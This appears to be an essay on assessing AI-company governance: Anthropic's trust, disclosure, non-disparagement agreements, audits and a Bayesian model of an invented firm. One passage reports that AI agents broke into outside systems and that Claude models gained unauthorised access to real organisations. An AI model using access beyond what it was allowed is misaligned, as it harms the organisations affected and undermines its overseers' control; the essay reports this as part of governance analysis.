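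A leak filled part of that gap. Reuters obtained a copy of the draft in September, and The Straits Times reported the founders' 50.1% share four weeks before Anthropic confirmed it. Leaked documents are generally safer to rely on than leaked conversations, because someone can later compare the report with the original. Reports copied from other reports are less safe. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* gives the founders' share as 51% instead of 50.1%. According to the same article, the trust's fourth director needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are expected to control, but an assessor should look for that rule in the filing before relying on it.

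Lawsuits are the best source on how guardians behave, but they cover only companies that have been sued. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI produced sworn accounts of how its directors prepared to dismiss Sam Altman. No trial has exposed Anthropic's board in the same way. OpenAI may look more troubled than Anthropic partly because outsiders have seen more of its records, and an assessor comparing the two should allow for that.

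Company statements come last because the company chooses both the facts and the wording. They are more useful when they concede a weakness. In December 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson said that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", even once it appointed three of the five directors (TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). This was an admission to anyone worried about safety, but customers wanted to hear it after OpenAI's crisis, so Anthropic had a reason to stress the trust's limits. The spokesperson also said that the trust elected "presently one of five seats". This described the trust's right to fill the seat, and Anthropic didn't announce the first director the trust had chosen until the following May.

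### Minutes, and decisions nobody took

Nearly all of these sources lack board minutes, and even minutes leave out the plans and objections that people dropped before a meeting.

Delaware law gives stockholders limited access to a company's closed records. Anyone who owns even one share can demand to inspect the minutes of the board and its committees if she has a proper purpose, such as investigating credible signs of misconduct. Anthropic's listing therefore extended this right to anyone who can afford a share. A court won't enforce a request based on curiosity, and the company may insist that the stockholder keep what she reads confidential. The trustees' own minutes are harder to obtain, because the right covers the company's records and the trust is a separate body.

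A Delaware public benefit corporation must also give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. Management writes this statement, so it deserves the same weight as the company's other statements. But stockholders could ask for the same figures each time, such as how many board decisions the trustees received advance notice of and how many they objected to. A company that had reported these figures once would find it awkward to omit them later.

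### What former staff are free to say

People who have worked at a company can describe things that aren't in any filing, unless they have promised not to. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, and those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused, and said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

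Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents with such terms and his signature, though he may not have read them closely. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement promises and said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. That July, Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

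These agreements make the absence of public critics very hard to interpret. Suppose eight people with serious concerns leave a company, and each independently has a 50% chance of speaking publicly. The chance that all eight stay quiet is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, so an outsider who hears nothing can be fairly confident that there weren't eight such people. If an agreement reduces each person's chance of speaking to 10%, the chance that all eight stay quiet rises to 43%, and the outsider learns very little from hearing nothing. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would also give a large difference. Because OpenAI's agreements were secret, outsiders before May 2024 didn't know which calculation to use.

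An assessor should ask to see a company's standard exit agreement before she counts its critics, because the agreement may bar former employees from criticizing the company. Even if the company has removed that clause, they may not speak freely, since they may still own shares, need references or have a duty to protect confidential information.

Current employees sometimes speak as well, and Rosenbacke and colleagues describe two people at Anthropic who did so in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests the company's alignment work, stayed. He put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger's statement is some evidence that a senior employee can criticise Anthropic and keep his job. But both men were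 talking about the danger of the technology, and their statements don't show whether the trustees could stop a release.

### What silence shows

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) show that if sellers know their own quality and can prove it for free, buyers should assume the worst about any seller who offers no proof.

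To see why, suppose that firms' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100. Buyers first value a silent firm at the average, 50. Every firm above 50 gains by publishing its proof, so it does. The remaining silent firms lie between 0 and 50, so buyers cut their valuation to 25. Firms between 25 and 50 then publish too. The valuation keeps halving, to 12.5 and then 6.25, and the seventh is below 1. In the end, only a firm whose quality is 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

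By this reasoning, a company that could publish its trust agreement and doesn't must have a very weak trust. But the argument depends on assumptions that often don't hold for real companies.

A firm may lose something by publishing. If it would lose 15 points, it publishes only when the proof would raise buyers' valuation of it by more than 15. The process then stops with firms below 30 staying silent and buyers valuing them at 15, since a firm at exactly 30 would gain 15 points by publishing and lose 15. For a company with a mission, the harm might be that publishing the guardians' plans helps people who want to get around them. It is harder to see a similar harm in publishing a voting threshold.

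A firm may also be silent because it has no proof. Suppose that, at every level of quality, only half the firms have proof. Buyers can't distinguish a good firm without proof from a bad one that is hiding something. Firms with proof publish it if their quality is above some level *t*, which settles at the average quality of all the silent firms, 100 × (√2 − 1), or about 41. Silence therefore lowers buyers' estimate of a firm's quality only from 50 to 41.

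How much a company's silence counts should depend on what it could have disclosed. Nobody can prove in advance that trustees would refuse a profitable release, so the absence of such proof means almost nothing. Withholding an existing trust agreement should count for more, because the company could post it on its website immediately.

A company may not disclose a problem because it doesn't know about it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside systems. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, and later a fourth, so its earlier silence about them wasn't necessarily concealment. The case also shows that one company's disclosure can make another's silence more informative. If OpenAI published how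 often its safety committee had changed a release, people would reasonably ask why Anthropic didn't publish the equivalent.

Buyers may not notice silence at all. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) with a two-player game. The first player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The second player then guessed the number. The first earned more when the guess was high, and the second when it was accurate. In theory, the first player would reveal every number except perhaps 1.

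In the experiment, players with high numbers usually revealed them, and players with low numbers often kept quiet. Many of the guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. The players who held the numbers had predicted these guesses fairly accurately, so hiding a low number was a sensible choice. The guessers did better with repeated feedback on their mistakes. People who judge a company's governance rarely get such feedback, because they may never find out what an unpublished agreement contained.

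The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. A trust with strong powers might please a safety researcher but alarm a customer who remembers OpenAI's crisis, so a company could keep the trust's terms private because they are strong.

### How one inference from silence fared

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments on a site called AI Lab Watch, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that public information was consistent with a trust that stockholders could easily overrule. Anthropic had mentioned a "supermajority" without giving a percentage, and he could hardly think of a reason to withhold the number unless it would look bad.

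Readers of the post offered other explanations. One suggested that Anthropic was worried about seeming too vulnerable to a crisis like OpenAI's. Another doubted this because the main investors presumably knew the terms already, and Stein-Perlman noted that the company sometimes boasted about the trust's independence. A third said that Anthropic generally didn't let its employees clarify its commitments. If so, employees would have stayed silent even if the terms were excellent.

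That June, Stein-Perlman ordered Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and published the missing numbers in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. Until November 2025, stockholders could approve changes to the charter's provisions on the trust in two ways. The first required a majority in each of three groups: the founders' voting stock, the preferred stock from the first funding round, and the other voting preferred stock. The second required 75% of all the votes. After that date, the first route would require 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the first-round stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock, and the second would require 85% of all the votes. Both routes also required 75% of the board to agree.

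The board requirement gave the trust less protection in June 2024 than in July. In June the trust had the right to elect one of five directors, so the other four made up 80% of the board and could approve a change over that director's objection. In July it gained the right to elect a second, which would leave the others with only 60%. But if one of the trust's seats were empty and the rule counted only directors in office, the others would hold three of four seats, or exactly 75%, which could have removed this protection.

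The table compares Stein-Perlman's concerns with that charter and with accounts of the 2026 prospectus.

| Concern in 2024 | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Other people could change or end the trust without the trustees' consent | By the listing, ending it reportedly took all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders | Right |
| Large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could easily assemble the votes | Both now get Class N shares, which normally carry no vote, and the founders must also agree | Wrong for 2026, still open for 2024 |
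| Stockholders could use their right to enforce the trust to subvert it | Someone told Stein-Perlman that this right is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trust breaks its rules | Probably wrong, but still open without the agreement's text |
| The trust might not have elected a director in autumn 2023, as planned | Anthropic announced the election of Jay Kreps in May 2024 | Right about the delay |
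| The trust agreement might contain other damaging terms | Anthropic hadn't published the agreement by early October 2026 | Still open |
| Anthropic withheld the details because they were weak | Stein-Perlman found no major problem in the charter, and later tentatively called its thresholds "super reasonable" | Wrong for the charter, still open for the trust agreement |

He did best where he relied on something outsiders could observe. The trust had missed a date, and he later added that it had failed to replace two trustees who left in December 2023 and April 2024. This history of slow appointments was a better guide than an unpublished percentage, since in 2026 the trust again left a vacancy open for months, this time on the board.

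His inference from silence did worse, partly because the percentage wasn't secret. Anthropic hadn't published it, but it was in the charter, and Delaware would sell a copy to anyone who asked. An assessor should search the public records before drawing conclusions from a company's silence. To find the trust agreement, she should now start with the list of exhibits attached to the prospectus, because US securities rules generally require companies to file their charters, important contracts and any voting trust agreements. loops thought in October that Anthropic might publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement as exhibits. The voting agreement matters because the trust appears to have signed it, and it could restrict whom the trust may choose as a director.

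Stein-Perlman also mistakenly expected the threat to the trust to come from profit-seeking investors. By the end of 2026, the founders were in the strongest position to overrule it. Nobody could have inferred the founders' special share from Anthropic's silence in 2024, because Anthropic created the share two years later.

His readers also disagreed about the word "powerless". One would use it only if investors could trivially stop the trust, for example by a simple majority vote, and put the chance of that below 5%. The charter supports this reader's view, because the stockholders also needed the board's agreement. Another reader suggested that the trust might be as powerless as OpenAI's board was in 2023. That board had ample formal powers and lost anyway, so publishing Anthropic's trust agreement wouldn't settle whether that comparison holds.

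A more general comment under the post may be the most useful. Its writer thought that few governance structures work well in extreme cases, and that outsiders should expect mediocrity until they see substantial evidence otherwise. A company's difficulty in supplying that evidence is no reason to give it the benefit of the doubt. Outsiders can follow this advice without guessing why a company is silent, but they need a reasonable starting estimate, which has to come from past cases.

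### Whether new access reaches the boardroom

By December 2026, outsiders had gained or been promised several new ways to examine AI companies. Each gives better access to models and safety procedures than to the decisions of boards and trustees.

Evaluators embedded in the companies would probably see the most. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that independent evaluators can look and warn but can't stop anything.

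The details of these arrangements will matter more than the promise. Ordinary employees usually can't read board minutes, so an evaluator with an employee's access might learn that the company had released a model despite a failed test, but not whether the trustees had objected. She could find out only if her contract let her question them or see what the company had sent them. Outsiders would then learn what she found only if she were free to publish it. If she must sign a confidentiality agreement covering everything she sees, her silence will be as hard to interpret as that of OpenAI's former employees.

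The White House accord of 29 September 2026 comes closest to addressing board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). But the accord is voluntary, and a committee of a company's own directors, which Anthropic's board already has, gives outsiders no information unless its members publish what they do.

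Financial auditors routinely read a company's board minutes, because directors may have approved something that affects the accounts. An auditor under the accord could ask for the same access and report whether the committee received safety warnings before a release and whether the committee changed any decisions. If the companies limit the auditor to checking technical controls, the accord will reveal little about the people meant to protect their missions.

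Illinois law requires outside audits of large AI developers. An audit can show whether a company followed its own safety procedures, including any step that requires a named person's approval. It is less useful for showing whether that person would have felt able to refuse. Its value to outsiders will also depend on how much of it is made public, so an assessor shouldn't give a company credit for the audit until she has read the first report.

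California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, and must normally share the reports with their officers and directors at least every three months.

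Under that last rule, directors receive warnings, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know, but the public doesn't learn how they responded. The protection also covers only certain jobs and subjects. For example, an assistant to the trustees who learns that executives have pressed the trustees to drop an objection may not count as safety staff, and the pressure may be neither a violation of the act nor a specific danger. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised annual summaries of the reports that reach the state, which will give outsiders some idea of how often people use the law.

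Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record that could cover the decisions these measures miss. Before acting on an important decision, a company would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it. An outside supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary naming the person responsible and showing whether anyone had objected. The objectors' names would stay private so that junior staff could object safely.

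Anthropic or OpenAI could start publishing such summaries without waiting for a law or for each other. The summaries would help readers judge the guardians only if they included decisions by the board, the trustees and the safety committee. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the record to begin well before a release, which may be the last of hundreds of choices. By the time the guardians see a finished model, the company may already have filtered the training environments, chosen the tests and decided which incidents to call minor.

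## Turning the evidence into a probability and a decision

People who depend on a company have to act before the evidence is complete, however many records it publishes. Larkfield, an invented AI company, is run by its three founders and has five trustees who can block its releases. An assessor can estimate how reliable its governance is, but every number about Larkfield is a judgement, and another careful person might choose differently.

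Larkfield's machinery is *sound* if it would protect the mission in the next major conflict, and *weak* if it wouldn't. Its reliability is the probability that it is sound.

### A starting estimate before any test

Until Larkfield faces a conflict, the assessor can use only the reference class and the governance design. Suppose she finds two comparable guardians that were tested, and both failed to protect the mission. This is the case in the narrowest class of real examples, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. The success rate is 0%, but two failures are too few to show that no guardian ever succeeds.

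The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such small samples in the 18th century. If *s* of *n* past cases succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

For Larkfield this gives (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%. The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible before anyone looked at the cases. In effect it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record, so with no cases it gives 50%.

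Broader classes of real cases give similar answers. Counting all four conflicts at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, with one success, gives 33%. Adding the newspapers makes it one success in seven and gives 22%. Adding Hershey and Novo Nordisk as well makes it two in nine and gives 27%. The estimates are closer together than the raw shares, which range from 0% to 25%, partly because the rule adds the same two imaginary cases to each small sample. Those cases add no information about guardians. A common alternative adds only half a success and half a failure, which would start Larkfield at 17%.

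Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Laplace's rule to estimate how far to trust new software if every earlier product of the same development method had worked. Five successes out of five would give the new product a 6/7 (86%) probability of working, which leaves a considerable chance of failure. They also warned that the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way, and that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. There is also no convincing measure of how similar two companies' trusts or boards are.

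The assessor can then adjust for Larkfield's design. If it blocks a method that opponents used to defeat an earlier guardian, she might raise her estimate to 30% or 35%. If the founders can abolish the trust and she thinks there is a 90% chance they would in a major conflict, her estimate can't exceed 10%. Upward adjustments should be small, because commercial governance ratings predicted trouble poorly. She also shouldn't lower the estimate for a fault that the failed guardians shared, because their failures already reflect it.

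### What one conflict adds

Suppose Larkfield's trustees now ask for a two-week delay that would cost the company very little, and management grumbles but agrees. The assessor thinks the trustees would get their way in a conflict this mild 95% of the time if the governance is sound and 80% of the time if it is weak.

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. With a starting estimate of 25%, 100 out of 400 companies like Larkfield would have sound machinery and 300 would have weak machinery. In the mild conflict, 95 of the sound companies and 240 of the weak ones would pass. Of the 335 that pass, 95 are sound, or 28%, so the trustees' success raises the estimate by 3 percentage points.

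Now suppose the conflict was severe enough that weak governance would probably have failed. The founders wanted a release that the trustees considered dangerous, and a large investor threatened to withdraw, but the trustees still stopped the release. If sound governance passes such a test 90% of the time and weak governance 20%, then 90 of 100 sound companies and 60 of 300 weak ones pass. The estimated probability that the company's governance is sound rises from 25% to 60%.

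The ratio of the two pass rates determines how strongly a success suggests that the machinery is sound. It is about 1.2 for the mild conflict and 4.5 for the severe one. An assessor who isn't sure of either rate can still estimate how many times more likely the success was with sound machinery than with weak machinery. To raise her probability that the machinery is sound from 25% to 90% after a single success, she would need a ratio of 27. If sound machinery passes the test 90% of the time, weak machinery would have to pass it only about 3% of the time.

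If Larkfield's trustees lose the mild conflict, Larkfield falls into a group of 5 sound companies and 60 weak ones, and the estimate drops from 25% to 8%. Losing the severe conflict lowers it to 4%. As with a rehearsal, losing a mild conflict is more informative than winning one.

### Why five mild passes are not five pieces of evidence

Larkfield might point to five mild conflicts that its trustees won. Treating these as independent and applying Bayes' rule five times would raise the assessor's estimate too much, from 25% to 44%. The same trustees faced the same founders each time, so one underlying cause may explain all five results.

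Suppose the cause is that some companies have agreeable leaders who give way in every mild conflict, so these companies always pass, while the rest have a 50% chance of passing each one. Suppose also that 90 of the 100 sound companies and 180 of the 300 weak ones have agreeable leaders. The pass rates for a single conflict are still 95% and 80%. But after five passes, about 90 sound companies and 184 weak ones remain, so the estimated probability that a company is sound is 33% instead of 44%. After fifty passes it is still 33%. Once the assessor knows that the leaders are agreeable, she can't learn from another mild conflict what would happen if they stopped giving way.

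Engineers have the same problem with software that passes every test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, point out that the tests may be unusually easy, or that the checker may be missing failures. A press release describing every dispute as a success for the trustees is a company's equivalent of a faulty checker. If test results are strongly enough linked, a system that doesn't meet its reliability target can be almost certain to pass every test, so running more tests of the same kind adds no confidence.

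A long perfect record can even reduce confidence that a company is sound. Suppose that at 40 of the 300 weak companies, management lets the trustees see only disputes it is happy to lose, so those companies pass every time. The other 260 weak companies and the 100 sound ones pass each mild conflict independently, at the earlier rates of 80% and 95%.

| Mild conflicts won in a row | Chance that the machinery is sound |
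|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 50 | 16% |

The first fourteen or so successes rule out most ordinary weak companies. After that, the record begins to look too good, since even sound governance should have lost a few disputes by then. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall in confidence in cautious assessments of software. Their second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), adds that seeing some failures can occasionally leave an assessor more confident than seeing none. At Larkfield, one lost dispute among fifty would show that management had not staged them all.

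### How many passes high confidence requires

Severe conflicts would be much better evidence, but an assessor relying on test results alone needs many of them to be highly confident. If machinery has reliability *r* and the tests are independent, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability *r*ⁿ. Machinery that is 90% reliable has a 5.2% chance of passing 28 tests in a row and a 4.7% chance of passing 29. By convention, 29 straight passes are therefore enough to claim at least 90% reliability with 95% confidence.

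| Claimed reliability | Straight passes needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |

The 95% means that machinery less than 90% reliable would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all 29 times. It isn't the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. If she starts from Laplace's assumption and counts the two guardians who failed as earlier tests of the same machinery, she needs 58 straight passes to conclude that the machinery is 95% likely to be at least 90% reliable.

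No company will face 29 comparable major conflicts. At one every five years, they would take 145 years. By then the company would have replaced its founders and trustees many times and probably rewritten its charter, so the first and last conflicts would have tested different governance arrangements. The first failure would also end the run, and might leave no mission to protect. Smaller disputes are more frequent, but they don't test whether trustees can win a major one.

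Littlewood and Strigini described a similar limit for software that must almost never fail, such as an aircraft's flight controls. An observer who has seen a system run without failure, and has no other reason to trust it, should give it only an even chance of running for as long again. Getting to an even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore take a billion hours of observation, or about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, if Larkfield has kept its mission for six years, there is an even chance that it will do so for six more. That figure is for the company as a whole and includes the possibility that no major conflict arises, so it can't be used as the reliability of the trustees.

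Littlewood and Strigini concluded that better statistics wouldn't solve the problem, because the difficulty is "the paucity of evidence". Combining different kinds of evidence helps, but less than people hope. They mention a British guideline for nuclear plants that barred anyone from assuming safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well its makers had built it. An assessor of companies could set a similar ceiling, for example by never giving an untested guardian more than a 50% chance of protecting the mission.

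### Safeguards that fail before anyone needs them

A safeguard that has passed a severe test can still stop working afterwards. Chemical plants have shut-off valves that stay open for years and must close in an emergency. A valve that has rusted open is a latent failure. *Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) describes how engineers use periodic tests to find such faults and repair them.

If the safeguard fails at a constant rate of *λ* per year, and nobody has checked it for *T* years, the chance that it has already failed is

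1 − e^(−*λT*),

where e is about 2.718. At 5% a year, a safeguard that nobody has checked for ten years has a 39% chance of having failed unseen. With a thorough check and repair every year, the chance rises from zero to about 5% before each check. Its average is roughly *λT*/2, or 2.5%. The fair comparison with that average is the average over the ten unchecked years, which is 21%.

Governance can decay just as quietly. A company may replace loyal trustees one at a time with people who owe their careers to the founders. The trustees may stop getting the advance notice they are entitled to because the lawyer who sent it has left and no new trustee knows to ask for it. A vacancy may leave the trust without the votes it needs, or its budget for outside experts may run out. None of this matters until the trustees want to stop something, so the company can look unchanged for years.

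*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a chapter on safety software, distinguishes this kind of hidden breakdown from a fixed chance of failure each time a system is needed. Larkfield's trustees face both dangers. Suppose the assessor put their reliability at 60% after they passed the severe conflict, and nobody has checked the machinery in the ten years since. There is a 61% chance that the machinery hasn't decayed, so their reliability is now 0.60 × 0.61, or about 36%. With perfect yearly checks, it would have stayed near 59%.

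No real check finds every fault. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), describes a valve that operators can test fully only when the plant shuts down every four years. With only that test, the valve's average chance of being broken is 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which finds some faults, reduces this to 1.5%. Even an hourly partial test couldn't get it below 1.4%, because the faults it misses keep accumulating.

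An annual governance check would have the same weakness, because it can find empty seats and missing notices but not a gradual decline in the trustees' willingness to act. Suppose 3 points of Larkfield's 5% annual decay come from faults the check can find and 2 points from that decline. Even with careful annual checks, there is an 18% chance after ten years that the trustees are no longer willing to act. Together with the small chance of a recent visible fault, this lowers reliability from 60% to about 48%.

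The valve example also suggests testing much more often than emergencies occur, so that operators find a fault before they need the valve. A company that expects a major conflict about every five years should therefore check its guardians at least yearly, and again whenever it changes a trustee or a voting rule. The least realistic assumption in this calculation is that the rate is constant, because founders who foresee a fight with their trustees may start replacing them.

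### How high the probability must be

An estimate is useful only if it can be compared with what is at stake. Doctors often have to treat patients before they are certain of the diagnosis, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain how they can decide. If treating a sick patient brings a benefit *B*, and treating a healthy one does harm *H*, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above

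1 / (1 + *B*/*H*).

The same rule applies to relying on a company. Let *B* be what a person gains by relying on it rightly and *H* what she loses by relying on it wrongly, both compared with not relying on it at all. If *H* is nine times *B*, she needs to be more than 90% sure of the company before relying on it. If she relied on it at 60%, she would gain 1 unit six times in ten and lose 9 units four times in ten, an average loss of 3 units.

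The probability in this rule has to match the decision. An engineer who finds a dangerous fault in the middle of a major conflict, and must choose between telling only the trustees and going to the authorities, should use the trustees' reliability. Most people decide earlier, when there may never be a conflict. They should also allow for the chance of a major conflict while they depend on the company (*c*) and the chance that the leaders choose the mission themselves (*g*). The mission is then safe with probability

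1 − *c*(1 − *g*)(1 − *r*).

Take three people who are considering Larkfield, and let *g* be 0.5 for all of them.

| | Employee | Investor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Accept a job for four years | Buy shares it can't sell for eight years | Leave safety checks to the trustees for ten years |
| Loss if wrong, as a multiple of the gain if right | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Probability needed | 67% | 86% | 90% |
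| Chance of a major conflict (*c*) | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Mission safe if reliability is 25% | 89% | 81% | 78% |
| Mission safe if reliability is 60% | 94% | 90% | 88% |

The employee can accept the job at either reliability. Her loss is limited because she can resign if the company betrays its mission, so with these inputs she could accept even if the trustees were useless. If she instead thought a conflict was 90% likely and gave the founders only a 10% chance of choosing the mission, she would need the trustees to be at least 59% reliable to accept the job.

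The investor in the table is a charitable foundation that wants its money to support the mission. It should refuse at 25% and buy at 60%, so it has the most to gain from better evidence. Using the same estimates, an investor who cares only about profit should pay less for the shares at 60% reliability, because there is then a 40% chance that Larkfield will face a major conflict and put the mission first at his expense.

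The regulator should keep her own checks at both reliabilities. If she relies on the company's governance and it fails, the loss falls mostly on people who had no say in the decision, and many would say that loss should count for far more than nine times the gain from relying on it correctly. If it counted for 99 times the gain, she would need a 99% probability that the governance will protect the mission.

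People may also reasonably require a higher probability than the basic rule does. In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2003) asked people how likely a good outcome had to be before they would give up a guaranteed payment for a chance at it. People required a higher probability when the outcome depended on a stranger's honesty than when it depended on luck. If the prospect of betrayal makes the employee count her possible loss as three times the gain instead of twice, she needs a probability of 75%. A regulator has less reason to make this adjustment, because an unsafe product does the public the same harm whether the trustees were disloyal or unlucky.

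Sometimes it is best to gather more evidence before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making (1980)* sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the higher one, and test first in between. Larkfield's investor is in the middle range and should ask for the trust agreement and the dates of recent notices to the trustees before buying. The employee doesn't need to ask, because no answer about the trustees would change her decision.

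Lowering the stakes may also be easier than raising the probability. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing a plant or an aircraft so that its safety doesn't depend on nearly perfect software. A regulator could similarly let Larkfield's trustees supervise ordinary releases and keep her own inspectors for the most dangerous models. The foundation could buy fewer shares, or negotiate a right to sell them if the founders abolish the trust.

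### Whether such numbers are false precision

Critics can fairly object that nobody has measured the 90% and 20% pass rates, and that Bayes' rule turns two guesses into a figure that looks scientific. Some engineers object to estimates of software reliability on the same grounds. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that offers no guidance on certain methods of predicting reliability because their results don't deserve confidence. An assessor with two past cases should hesitate to give a number if specialists with thousands of test results decline to.

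Nearly twenty years after first making their argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) answered their critics in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The critics had said that people are tempted to delude themselves with such numbers. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone expresses it, and that probabilities let people state and compare their doubts. They consider it "a benefit, not a defect" if a calculation shows little reason for confidence. The statement "Larkfield has robust governance" is also an estimate, but nobody can tell what evidence would count against it.

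The best response to the objection is to vary the inputs and see whether the decision changes. If weak machinery would pass the severe test 40% of the time instead of 20%, Larkfield's estimate after passing falls from 60% to 43%. If it would pass only 10% of the time, the estimate rises to 75%. An honest assessor would therefore report a range of about 40% to 75%. The starting estimate matters at least as much as this pass rate.

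| Starting estimate | After a mild pass | After a severe pass | After two independent severe passes | After a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 33% | 69% | 1% |
| 25% | 28% | 60% | 87% | 4% |
| 50% | 54% | 82% | 95% | 11% |
| 75% | 78% | 93% | 98% | 27% |

Someone who needs to be more than 90% confident that the trustees themselves are reliable can rely on them after they pass one severe test only if she started above 67% confidence. An untested company's documents couldn't justify starting that high. If she started at 25%, even two severe tests passed wouldn't be quite enough. Passing a mild test changes her confidence very little, wherever she started.

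The three people in the earlier example need less, because they also count the chance that the trustees are never needed. After one severe pass, the employee accepts the job at every starting estimate in the table. The foundation buys unless it started near 10%. The regulator keeps her checks if she started at 10% or 25% but could give them up if she started at 50%. Two officials who disagree about Larkfield can therefore discuss why one started at 25% and the other at 50%, instead of arguing about whether its governance is "strong".

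The objection is still right about how people use such numbers. A reader may remember "60%" and forget the guesses behind it, and an assessor who wants a particular answer can choose inputs that produce it. She can guard against both by writing down the pass rates before she learns how the conflict ended, publishing them with the result, and asking someone who distrusts the company for a second set. If the two sets lead to different decisions, she should report both.
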